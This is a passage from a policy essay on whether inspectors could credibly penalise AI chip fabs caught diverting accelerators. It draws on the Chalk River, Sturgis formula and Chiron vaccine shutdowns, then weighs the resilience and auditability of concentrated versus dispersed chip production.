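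The regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, was slow to use its power. The commission's *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades*, a review by the consultancy Talisman International (2008), gives a day-by-day account. The reactor tripped on 16 November, and the commission's staff let AECL restart it the same day, although they knew about the pumps. On 19 November AECL shut it for four days of planned maintenance. The staff then said they were preparing a strong letter advising against a restart. AECL decided to keep the reactor shut, and the commission never sent the letter.

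The commission's president, Linda Keen, later said that it had never ordered a shutdown. This was formally true, but its managers held that AECL needed a licence amendment to run the reactor without the connections. An amendment required a safety case and a hearing, and neither side had a procedure for deciding quickly whether the reactor could run safely in the meantime. They also disagreed about what the licence said. The Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009) says that the licence required the connections, whereas Talisman International found that they were a commitment by AECL and not a specific licence condition.

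On 8 December the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, asked for an immediate hearing. Keen said she was waiting for AECL's application, which AECL expected to complete by the 13th. Without waiting for it, the Government of Canada issued its *Directive to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission Regarding the Health of Canadians* (2007), telling the regulator to take account of patients who depend on isotopes. The directive reached Keen on the morning of 11 December, and that afternoon the government introduced a bill to let the reactor run for 120 days despite the licence conditions on the pumps.

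The bill had all-party support in the House of Commons and became law the next day. Keen said the bill allowed a state company to regulate itself, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Regulatory bypass*. AECL restarted the reactor on 16 December, 27 days into a shutdown planned to last four days.

Lunn told a parliamentary committee, "If we had not acted, people would have died." The cabinet removed Keen as president on 15 January 2008. She sued and lost because she held the presidency "at pleasure", meaning the cabinet could remove her without cause. The judge added that the process would have been unfair if the presidency had come with the stronger protection she had as an ordinary member of the commission.

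Parliament may have been right about the immediate risk. An earthquake severe enough to matter was unlikely within 120 days, and the prime minister cited independent experts who thought the reactor safe. But the law also spared AECL the consequences of leaving the work undone for almost two years.

Earlier stoppages had caused less trouble because a second reactor on the site, NRX, could also make isotopes, an AECL executive told Canadian MPs (*House of Commons Hansard #35 of the 39th Parliament, 2nd session*, 2007). AECL had built two replacement reactors, but design and construction faults kept them from making any isotopes, according to testimony to a House of Commons committee.

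The directive was still in force in late 2025. Talisman International recommended that the commission seek power to impose fines without going through the justice department, and the commission promised a written procedure for graduated enforcement. None of this created another source of isotopes. In 2009 and 2010, shortages at times reached 70 percent of world demand, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Medical radioisotopes*.

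### A sixth of America's baby formula

Closing a plant can cause a national shortage even if the plant supplies less than half the market. Abbott, an American health company, had about 40 percent of the US market for infant formula in early 2022, and its factory in Sturgis, Michigan, made about 40 percent of Abbott's US supply. The factory therefore supplied about 16 percent of the US market (0.4 × 0.4). Both 40 percent figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), an audit of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects American food and drug plants.

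The FDA had many warnings about Abbott's Sturgis plant. In 2019 its inspectors found that Abbott was not testing enough samples of finished powder. The pandemic stopped routine inspections in 2020. In February 2021 a whistleblower sent a safety complaint to the Labor Department, which forwarded it to the FDA. Somebody there archived the email by mistake, and nobody found it for more than 15 months. In September 2021 inspectors found that Abbott was not keeping the plant clean and that some workers were not washing their hands properly. The inspectors asked Abbott to make improvements voluntarily.

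In October 2021 the whistleblower sent a second complaint, this time directly to the FDA. Copies for the agency's leaders got lost, probably in its mailroom. Officials planned to inspect the plant in early January but postponed the visit because of a Covid outbreak there. The inspection began on 31 January 2022, 102 days after the complaint arrived. By mid-February samples had confirmed *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill young infants, in parts of the plant that did not touch the formula. Abbott stopped production and recalled several products on 17 February.

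The FDA knew of four infants who fell ill after drinking formula from the Sturgis plant, and two of them died. It could not establish that the formula was the cause, and the bacteria it found in the plant did not match the samples from sick infants.

Losing 16 percent of supply caused so much trouble partly because the pandemic had already strained deliveries. The recall also removed formula already in shops and homes. And Sturgis was a critical producer of special formulas for children with metabolic disorders, who could not just switch brands.

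The record suggests that the FDA delayed mostly because of lost mail, vacant posts and Covid, though fear of a shortage did affect its later decisions. FDA (2022), the agency's own review, found that its leaders had to weigh contamination against the risk of families having no formula, although availability does not normally affect how the agency enforces food safety. Even so, production stopped within days of the positive samples.

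In May 2022 Abbott accepted a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, and prepared to reopen under supervision. The plant had just restarted when a storm flooded it in mid-June and stopped production again. Congress later required makers of critical foods to report serious interruptions within five business days and the FDA to inspect formula plants every year. The auditors also recommended that the agency write procedures for ordering a formula recall itself, but the HHS Office of Inspector General still listed that recommendation as unimplemented in 2026.

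### A vaccine plant that another country closed

In the clearest case of a regulator closing a dominant plant, most of the people who used its product lived abroad. Chiron, a Californian company, made flu vaccine in Liverpool and expected to provide the United States with 46 to 48 million doses for the winter of 2004, nearly half the country's supply.

On 25 August 2004 Chiron told the FDA that routine tests had found bacteria in about 4.5 million doses, according to an FDA chronology. The company held back all of its vaccine for more tests but kept saying it would deliver. British inspectors visited from 28 to 30 September. They found that contamination had been rising since March and was far above the previous two years' levels, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Chiron's Curse*. On 5 October Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, suspended the plant's licence for three months.

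The MHRA took five days to act after its inspection and did not warn the FDA. The MHRA's chief executive said British law did not let him tell the Americans beforehand. Chiron had sent its report on the contamination to the MHRA on 24 September, but the FDA received it only after the suspension, according to CIDRAP's *FDA mishandled Chiron vaccine problems, congressman says*.

FDA inspectors began examining the plant on 10 October, and five days later the agency ruled out every dose for American use. Chiron's retests of the other batches had found no bacteria, but the agency did not think this guaranteed they were sterile. More vaccine would have taken over six months to make, so health officials asked clinics to save what they had for people at high risk. The MHRA later extended the suspension to April 2005, which led other manufacturers to consider entering the American market, according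 to California Healthline's *Chiron Flu Vaccine Manufacturing Plant Suspension Extended, Other Companies Weigh Market Entry*.

The MHRA may have found it easier to act because few of the people who lost their vaccine were British. It would also have had little reason to keep a contaminated plant open for anyone.

### Why only one government reopened the plant

| | Chalk River, 2007 | Sturgis, 2022 | Liverpool, 2004 |
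|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supply | Over half of the world's isotopes | About 16% of US formula | Nearly half of US flu vaccine |
| From first warning to stoppage | 14 days | About a year | 41 days |
| Who stopped production | Operator, under pressure | Company, during an inspection | Regulator |
| Outcome | Parliament overruled the regulator | Regulator acted late | Regulator acted, and users paid |

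Production stopped in all three cases, so a large market share does not make a plant impossible to close. Canadian politicians could overrule their regulator because the isotopes were good, and restarting the reactor gave hospitals what they needed. But ordering Chiron to ship its vaccine would not have solved the shortage, because the doses might have been contaminated.

A fab that has diverted chips is in the same position as Chalk River. The chips it sells to declared customers work, so a government could quickly end the shortage by ordering shipments to resume. A closure would also mostly hurt people it does not protect. Parents who could not find formula still had an interest in its being clean, but a cloud company waiting for accelerators gains little from an inspector's search for 5,000 missing ones.

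These three cases are well known because they caused shortages. Regulators may often correct violations at dominant plants without anyone outside noticing, so the three cases can't show how often enforcement fails.

### Penalties that leave the plant running

Since inspectors may not be able to close a fab for long, they need penalties that they can actually use. In the earlier example, a $500 million fine that the owner thought 80 percent likely would have an expected cost of 0.95 × 0.8 × $500 million = $380 million. That is about eight times the expected cost of a closure, although the closure would be ten times as expensive if it happened. Several penalties would leave most of the supply intact:

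- **Holding one customer's shipments.** TSMC did this to Sophgo. It works well when the customer is the cheat and is small. Nvidia supplies most AI accelerators, so holding its chips would be almost the same as closing the plant.
- **Fines.** These do not reduce output, but they deter only if governments impose them, and no penalty against TSMC in the Sophgo case appears to be public. A fine is also nearly meaningless for a state-owned plant like Chalk River, because the government would be paying itself.
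- **Prosecuting managers.** The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into Abbott's formula business while the company was still producing. A manager who might go to prison has a reason to refuse an order to cheat, even if the company could afford the fine.
- **Extra inspectors.** The FDA's 2021 inspection at Sturgis lasted five days. After the consent decree, its staff spent 51 days there over six inspections by the end of 2022. Fifty permanent inspectors at a fab, at $300,000 a year each, would cost $15 million, which TSMC could easily pay.
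- **Supervised production.** The fab keeps running, but inspectors release each batch only after they have accounted for every die.

Supervised production looks the most useful of these options for a fab caught diverting chips. If inspectors hold every batch for two days, customers wait two extra days for the first batch, and after that chips arrive at the normal rate. For a plant that makes 90 percent of supply, the total loss is 1.8 days of demand, which four weeks of stock would cover. Unlike a fine, the hold also makes further diversion harder.

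Inspectors could also shut down only part of a site. Closing one of Fab 18's eight phases would cut its output by roughly an eighth. This makes sense only if the violation happened in one phase, which could be hard to establish if the company moves wafers between buildings.

All of these penalties need some cooperation. A company that wants to stay in business will usually accept inspectors and pay fines if its own government insists. If the government is behind the diversion, it can refuse both. Other countries could then stop servicing the fab's machines, but that would slowly close the only plant, and they would lose its output.

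Making the penalty automatic might help, because no official would have to take the blame for starting a shortage. A treaty could, for example, require shipments to pause whenever the account fails to balance. But Canada's Parliament set aside its own regulator's conditions in two days, so an automatic rule would last only as long as governments were willing to accept the shortage.

### Would anyone miss a month of new chips?

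Halting chip production would do less immediate harm than halting isotope production, because hospitals use up isotopes within days, while accelerators already in data centres would keep working. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and adds 2 a week. After a year it would have 204 units, or 196 if production stopped for four weeks, which is about 4 percent less. No existing service would have to stop, and it would be hard for a minister to say that people would have died.

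Chips also last in storage, so a fab could keep making dies during a halt and store them under guard. Chalk River could not do this with molybdenum, because the isotope it made decays within days. Inspectors could stop only the advanced packaging lines, so that phone and computer chips from the same fab still reached their buyers. They should avoid turning off the fab's machines, since a fab can take weeks to recover from a shutdown. If the packaging lines had 10 percent spare capacity after the halt, they would clear a four-week backlog in 40 weeks.

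The reply is much weaker if the halt is long. Accelerators have a useful life of only a few years, and a company that has built a data centre for chips that don't arrive is paying for an empty building. Even a short halt would be expensive for the supplier, since TSMC's revenue was already nearly $2 billion a week in early 2025.

The politics could also be harder than in Canada. Patients waiting for scans had public sympathy, but AI companies have money and lobbyists, and they can argue that a pause would help a foreign rival. A government that thinks a few months' lead in AI is vital may refuse to accept even a 4 percent loss.

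A closure would also achieve less at a fab than at a food or vaccine plant. Stopping Sturgis kept possibly contaminated formula away from infants, but stopping a fab can only prevent further diversion and deter other companies, because it does not recover the accelerators already diverted. If supervised production can do most of that, inspectors will struggle to justify a full closure.

The medical and food cases are therefore a poor guide to the harm a short chip stoppage would do, and probably overstate it. They are more useful as evidence of how institutions behave. Warnings get lost, regulators in different countries fail to tell each other what they know, and a legally independent official can lose her job for insisting on a procedure. These problems do not depend on the product, so a chip inspectorate should expect them. It could reduce them by giving its head a fixed term, agreeing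 in advance how a plant may run during a dispute, and setting deadlines for acting on complaints.

This evidence suggests that an inspector could credibly threaten to hold AI chips for a few weeks, provided the fab keeps running and other products still ship, but not to close the only leading-edge plant for six months. The plant's owner would probably know that the closure threat was not credible.

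## What spreading production does to supply and to auditing

An inspector could close one plant in ten far more easily than the only plant, and buyers would be safer with somewhere else to go. Governments and companies can reduce their dependence on one source in five main ways:

- hold a stockpile of finished chips or materials
- keep spare capacity, meaning production lines that normally stand idle
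- qualify a second source, so that another plant can already make the same part
- have one company run plants in several countries
- build rival national supply chains, each complete from materials to finished chips

These remedies protect against different things, and some make an audit harder.

| Remedy | Resilience | Auditability | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Covers weeks, not years | Easy to count if declared, a loophole if hidden | Gives the victim time to find other suppliers |
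| Spare capacity | Helps only if it is at another site | Inspectors must also watch the idle lines | No help if the same government controls both sites |
| Second source | Covers long stoppages | Two companies' designs and records to check | Helps if the plants answer to different governments |
| One company, several countries | Covers local disasters, after months of moving work | One set of records, but several governments must agree | Weakens each host state, but not the company |
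| Rival national chains | Protects only users inside each chain | A rival may refuse inspectors altogether | Strongest protection against foreign pressure |

### What the remedies cost

Stockpiling accelerators is expensive mainly because they lose value as they age. Suppose the world buys $5 billion of them a week and keeps four weeks' supply, worth $20 billion. If accelerators lose a third of their value each year and financing costs 8 percent a year, the stock costs about $6.7 billion in lost value and $1.6 billion in financing. The total is $8.3 billion a year, or about 3 percent of annual sales. Stocks of gases, chemicals and spare parts are usually much cheaper.

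Spare capacity also costs money. If TSMC left a tenth of its 2026 investment idle, about $6 billion of buildings and machines would earn nothing. TSMC does not want to do this. Its chief executive told investors in October that the company did not want to leave business to others, as 张 reports. But TSMC does convert 5 nm machines to 3 nm production and shift work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. In an emergency, it could do the same to replace some of the missing output, by making fewer of its less urgent products.

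A company that uses a second foundry must do much of its chip design work twice. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung has finished designing its own version of Tesla's next self-driving chip. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that TSMC will make a slightly different version because each foundry turns a design into silicon in its own way. Tesla therefore pays for two layouts, two sets of masks and two rounds of testing. Each foundry also makes fewer wafers of the chip, so each has less to learn from in raising the yield.

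TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. If quarterly revenue stayed at the $53.3 billion TSMC forecast for the fourth quarter, 3 to 4 points would be $6.4 billion to $8.5 billion a year. Customers pay part of this, since TSMC's prices depend partly on where it makes the chip, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

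Spreading production abroad would cost about as much as the four-week stockpile. If 30 percent of production is abroad when the home plants stop, users still get 0.3 weeks of supply for each week of the stoppage, while the stockpile provides four weeks in total. The two provide the same amount when the stoppage lasts 4/0.3, or about 13 weeks. Stocks are the better purchase for shorter stoppages, such as those caused by an earthquake or a fire like the one at Naka, and plants abroad are better for longer ones, such as those caused by the destruction of a fab or a long blockade.

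Rival national chains are the most expensive remedy. BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that making every major region self-sufficient would take at least $1 trillion in initial investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. The estimate may be high, since the association represents companies that profit from global trade, but even half that amount would far exceed the cost of any other remedy.

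### One site or ten

Suppose one site makes all the world's accelerators and has a 2 percent chance each year of an outage that lasts the whole year. Now suppose instead that ten sites each make a tenth of the supply, each with the same 2 percent chance, independent of the others. The expected loss is 2 percent of a year's output in both cases (0.02 × 100 percent, or 10 × 0.02 × 10 percent).

With ten sites, outages become much more common. The chance that at least one site stops in a given year is

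1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

But a very large loss becomes extremely unlikely. Half the supply or more is lost only if at least five sites stop in the same year, and the chance of that is about 252 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵, or less than one in a million.

Spreading production across ten sites doesn't change the expected loss of output, but it reduces the expected shortage because stocks absorb small losses. With four weeks of stock, losing the only site for a year leaves users 48 weeks short. Losing one of ten sites for a year removes 5.2 weeks of supply, of which stocks cover four, so users are only 1.2 weeks short. Averaged over many years, the shortage is 0.96 weeks of demand a year with one site and 0.31 with ten. If the surviving sites can raise their output by 3 percent, the ten-site average drops to about 0.09, while the one-site average stays the same because no other site is running.

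### When the sites fail together

The ten sites are much less safe if one event can stop them all. They might depend on one supplier of machines or chemicals, or run the same faulty software. Suppose a shared cause has a 1 percent chance each year of stopping all ten, and that this accounts for half of each site's risk, with the other half local.

| | One site | Ten independent sites | Ten sites, half the risk shared |
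|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of output | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that at least one site stops | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Chance of losing half or more | 2% | Under one in a million | 1% |
| Average shortage with four weeks of stock (weeks of demand a year) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

When half of each site's risk comes from causes that all ten sites share, a catastrophic loss is more than 10,000 times as likely as it would be if the sites were independent. It is still half as likely as with a single site. A planner with ten sites should therefore look for shared causes before paying for an eleventh.

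Geography can have the same effect. If six of the ten sites stand on one fault line, a single earthquake could stop all six. If the chance of such an earthquake is 1 percent a year, the yearly chance of losing most of the supply is at least 1 percent, however safe the other four sites are.

In August 2018, a virus on a newly installed machine spread through TSMC's network and stopped equipment at sites in northern, central and southern Taiwan. The company recovered within days. An earthquake would have hit some of those sites much harder than others, but the distance between them did not protect them from the virus. TSMC's plants abroad would share a similar risk if they used the same network and software. The control system that passes improvements from one 2 nm plant to the next could, in principle, also pass on mistakes.

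Some shared suppliers pose a more immediate risk than others. Chipmakers would have time to respond to the loss of ASML, but a contaminated chemical from a shared supplier could ruin wafers at every site within days.

### When two sites refuse inspectors

The arithmetic for inspections is similar to that for outages. If each site's government has a 90 percent chance of admitting inspectors, a single site has a 90 percent chance of a complete audit and a 10 percent chance of none. With ten sites under ten governments that decide independently, average coverage is still 90 percent, but the chance of a complete audit falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

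A gap of this size harms an audit much more than it harms supply. If two of the ten sites stop working, users still get 80 percent of their chips and can reserve them for the most urgent uses. But if two sites refuse inspectors, the audit covers at most 80 percent of production, and anyone who wants untracked chips knows which sites to approach. The chip plant in the earlier worked example declared 350,000 accelerators a quarter. If ten sites shared that output equally and two refused inspectors, 70,000 accelerators a quarter would go uncounted, compared with about 150 left in doubt by the best audit of the single plant.

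Better counting at the other eight sites wouldn't show how many accelerators the two closed sites make. Inspectors could estimate that from the suppliers that all ten sites share, although sharing them also allows the sites to fail together. If each accelerator uses eight memory stacks, the closed sites need 560,000 stacks a quarter, and a delivery of that size is hard to hide if the memory makers accept inspection. This would give inspectors a rough total but wouldn't show who received the accelerators.

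Inspecting more sites also takes more work, because a small plant needs the same random sample of 3,000 scrapped dies as a large one. Ten plants therefore need about ten times as many tests as one. At the earlier figure of $15 million a year for a team of 50 inspectors, ten teams would cost $150 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of a fab. Getting ten governments to agree is much harder than paying the inspectors.

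### New plants at the end of 2026

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the largest attempt so far to move leading-edge production out of Taiwan. On 4 December 2026 the company broke ground on its fifth fab there, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, spoke of investing an additional $100 billion. President Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion, and some reports, including *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026), described the $100 billion as new money. TSMC then explained that the money was part of its existing plan and that the total was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) had given the same total in July, for 12 fabs and packaging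 plants.

Only one of those plants is making chips in volume. The table combines dates from TSMC, GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). It also includes the main new plants elsewhere.

| Plant | Process | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
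| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Installing machines, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Machines due in September 2027, volume production by 2030 |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | Not announced | Construction beginning, no production date |
| TSMC Arizona, first packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction |
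| TSMC Japan, second fab | 3 nm | Volume production due in 2028 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Trial runs due in December, mass production in 2027 |
| Intel, Arizona | 2 nm class | In production, mainly of Intel's own processors |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2 nm | Pilot line built, volume production planned for 2027 |

The first Arizona fab works well. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* reports yields comparable to those in Taiwan, and Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026. This answers an old doubt about whether TSMC could make advanced chips outside Taiwan. The chip count doesn't show how much of Apple's supply comes from Arizona, and a device can contain several of these chips.

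According to the City of Phoenix, about 30 percent of TSMC's 2 nm and newer capacity will be in Arizona once the announced fabs are complete. Nobody has given a completion date. TSMC was already using the 30 percent figure in 2025, before it announced four more Arizona plants, so the eventual share could be higher. But TSMC is also expanding quickly in Taiwan. It plans to more than double its yearly 2 nm output in 2027, before the third Arizona fab has all its machines. It is building two of its four new 3 nm fabs in Tainan, where it already has most of its 3 nm capacity.

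Even with 30 percent of production in Arizona, TSMC's customers would lose 0.7 × 52 = 36 weeks of supply if production in Taiwan stopped for a year, or 32 weeks after using four weeks of stock. That is a third less than the 48 weeks they would lose if all production were in Taiwan. It would still be a disaster, but governments could reserve the remaining chips for the most important uses.

Arizona currently offers accelerator buyers much less protection than this. TSMC has barely started building its packaging plant there, so Arizona dies that need CoWoS generally have to go to Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore stop most accelerators made with those dies too. For an auditor, the trip also adds a flight and two more handovers in which dies could go missing. Finishing the packaging plant would probably do more for accelerator supply in the next few years than starting a sixth fab.

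Samsung's plant in Taylor could matter more than its size suggests, because Samsung is a separate company with its own process. Reports of its progress conflict. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) described production as already under way in September, whereas *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (Free Press Journal, 2026) said even trial runs would start only in December. The September report may refer to early test wafers. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) argues that the plant's yields and steady output will decide whether Samsung can recover as a foundry, and neither is known yet.

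Intel already has a 2 nm-class process, but its newest fab is in the Phoenix area, where TSMC also has a fab, so a long regional power failure or water shortage could affect both companies. Rapidus, which Japan's government set up with a group of large companies in 2022, announced working 2 nm test transistors in July 2025. It has never made a chip in volume, and its plan to go straight to 2 nm without years of learning on older processes is very ambitious.

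TSMC may spread further within the United States. According to 张, it has sent a team to assess sites in Texas and is talking with Musk about Terafab, a plant he is planning there. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such plant. TSMC's chip production is therefore spreading to more places while remaining under one company's control.

### China's separate supply

China is building a supply chain that outsiders neither control nor inspect, and estimates of its output vary a lot. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across its whole range. These planned totals included dies already in stock, some of which may have been the ones TSMC made for Sophgo.

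A 910C has about four fifths of the computing speed of an H100, so 600,000 of them would equal roughly 480,000 H100s. This is a small part of the world's AI computing power, and an audit that covered everyone else could still reach more than nine tenths of new production. But it is enough for 48 clusters of 10,000 H100s, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites stop being reliable. That gap is acceptable if the audit is meant to estimate roughly how computing power is divided between countries, but not if it is meant to rule out a secret training run.

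Outsiders can estimate China's output from its machines, but only roughly. Suppose they work out that the foundry SMIC processes 5,000 wafers a month for AI chips. About 80 dies of 665 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so

good dies a year = 5,000 × 12 × 80 × yield

which gives 1.4 million at a yield of 30 percent and 2.9 million at 60 percent. The wafer count is invented, but the problem is real. Without access to the plant, uncertainty about the yield alone leaves more than a million dies in doubt.

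The memory check could also weaken if Chinese companies such as CXMT replace Samsung and SK hynix as Huawei's memory suppliers, because the evidence it relies on would then be inside China too.

American export controls have probably sped up the spread of chip production. When TSMC turns away Chinese designers' orders at 16 nm and below, as it began to do in November 2026, some designers will wait, some will accept older processes and some will go to SMIC. TSMC's records won't cover the orders that move to SMIC. The controls may still be worthwhile, since they limit the quality and number of China's chips in the meantime, but they reduce the concentration that makes them effective.

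### The case for keeping production together

Barnett calls the present concentration "a governance asset that should be actively preserved." He wants governments to use export controls on chipmaking machines to keep more countries from acquiring advanced fabs, so that there would be fewer plants to monitor under an agreement to restrain AI. He thinks losing the ability to track new production would be difficult to reverse, so he would act before anyone knows whether such an agreement will be needed.

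Scher and colleagues add that fabs are more worrying than chips because a shipment of accelerators gives a country a few years of computing power, while a fab can keep producing chips for much longer. They are especially concerned about a country that joins an agreement, builds up its chip industry as a member in good standing and then withdraws.

The case for dispersal rests on the damage a long stoppage would do. Disruptions from earthquakes and gas shortages have so far been brief, or the lost supply could be replaced. A war over Taiwan would cause a long stoppage that other suppliers couldn't make up for, and Bloomberg Economics estimated its first-year cost in the trillions of dollars. Keeping production concentrated to make it easier to audit would mean accepting that danger now for the sake of an international audit that doesn't yet exist and that governments may never carry out.

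Barnett's best reply is that the option would be very hard to get back. Governments can pay for more fabs later, but they can't easily remove the skills and machines from a country that already has them. He also expects his proposals to cost relatively little today. That seems right for refusing machines to a country without advanced fabs, but it would be wrong for a policy that kept TSMC from building in Arizona or Japan, since he does not weigh how much a long supply interruption would harm users.

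Part of the disagreement is about how bad an interruption would be. Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast might not mind a year without new accelerators, but leading-edge fabs also make processors for phones, computers and scientific equipment. A war would also be a terrible way to slow AI down, and Barnett himself warns that a conflict between the United States and China would rule out the diplomacy an agreement needs.

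The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett is mostly concerned about which countries have fabs, while resilience depends largely on how far apart the fabs are. Scher and Thiergart estimate that monitoring AI chip production would require watching fewer than 20 fabs. Ten more buildings on two campuses in Phoenix would add to that work, but inspectors would need permission from only one more government. Barnett's minimum demand is that chipmaking machines go only to places likely to comply with future verification, which new fabs in the United States and Japan might well satisfy.

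### Would the new hosts accept inspectors?

Spreading production among countries that accept inspection could serve both aims and would also make penalties more believable. If a plant makes a tenth of the world's supply and inspectors close it for 12 weeks, the world loses 1.2 weeks of output, which four weeks of stock can easily cover, and the owner knows this. In the earlier example, the owner of the only plant put the chance of a closure at 1 percent, which made the expected penalty about $48 million. Suppose the owner of a plant a tenth the size puts the chance at 50 percent and would lose $500 million. The expected penalty is then 0.95 × 0.5 × $500 million, or about $240 million, even though the closure would cost this owner only a tenth as much.

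The United States is receiving most of the new plants, but it is the country least certain to admit inspectors under this scheme. Taiwan depends on other countries for its defence, and they could probably persuade it to admit inspectors. No country has that kind of leverage over the United States. The United States has let the IAEA inspect listed civilian nuclear sites since 1980, which is a partial precedent, but it excludes sites that matter to national security. A government that regards AI as a military technology could exclude its leading-edge fabs for the same reason. Moving production from Tainan to Phoenix may therefore reduce the risk to supply while making an audit less likely.

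Governments could avoid some of this by making inspection a condition of buying EUV machines. ASML would sell only to fabs that admit inspectors, and would stop servicing the machines if a host country later expelled the inspectors. Fabs, packaging plants and memory plants would be spread out, while machine-making, whose loss would take longer to cause harm, stayed concentrated. However, whoever controls ASML's exports could capture the whole system. The rule would also need the support of the Dutch and American governments, and the American government would have to accept inspectors in Arizona.

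The threat to withhold EUV machines would give China almost no reason to accept inspections, because China already can't buy the machines. Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine by late 2025, according to press reports, although it had not yet produced working chips. If they succeed, the threat will become even weaker. China would need some other reason to admit inspectors to SMIC, and the most plausible one is access for its own inspectors to the fabs in Taiwan and Arizona. Such an agreement would resemble the missile treaties more than export controls, because each side would open its plants in return for the other doing the same.
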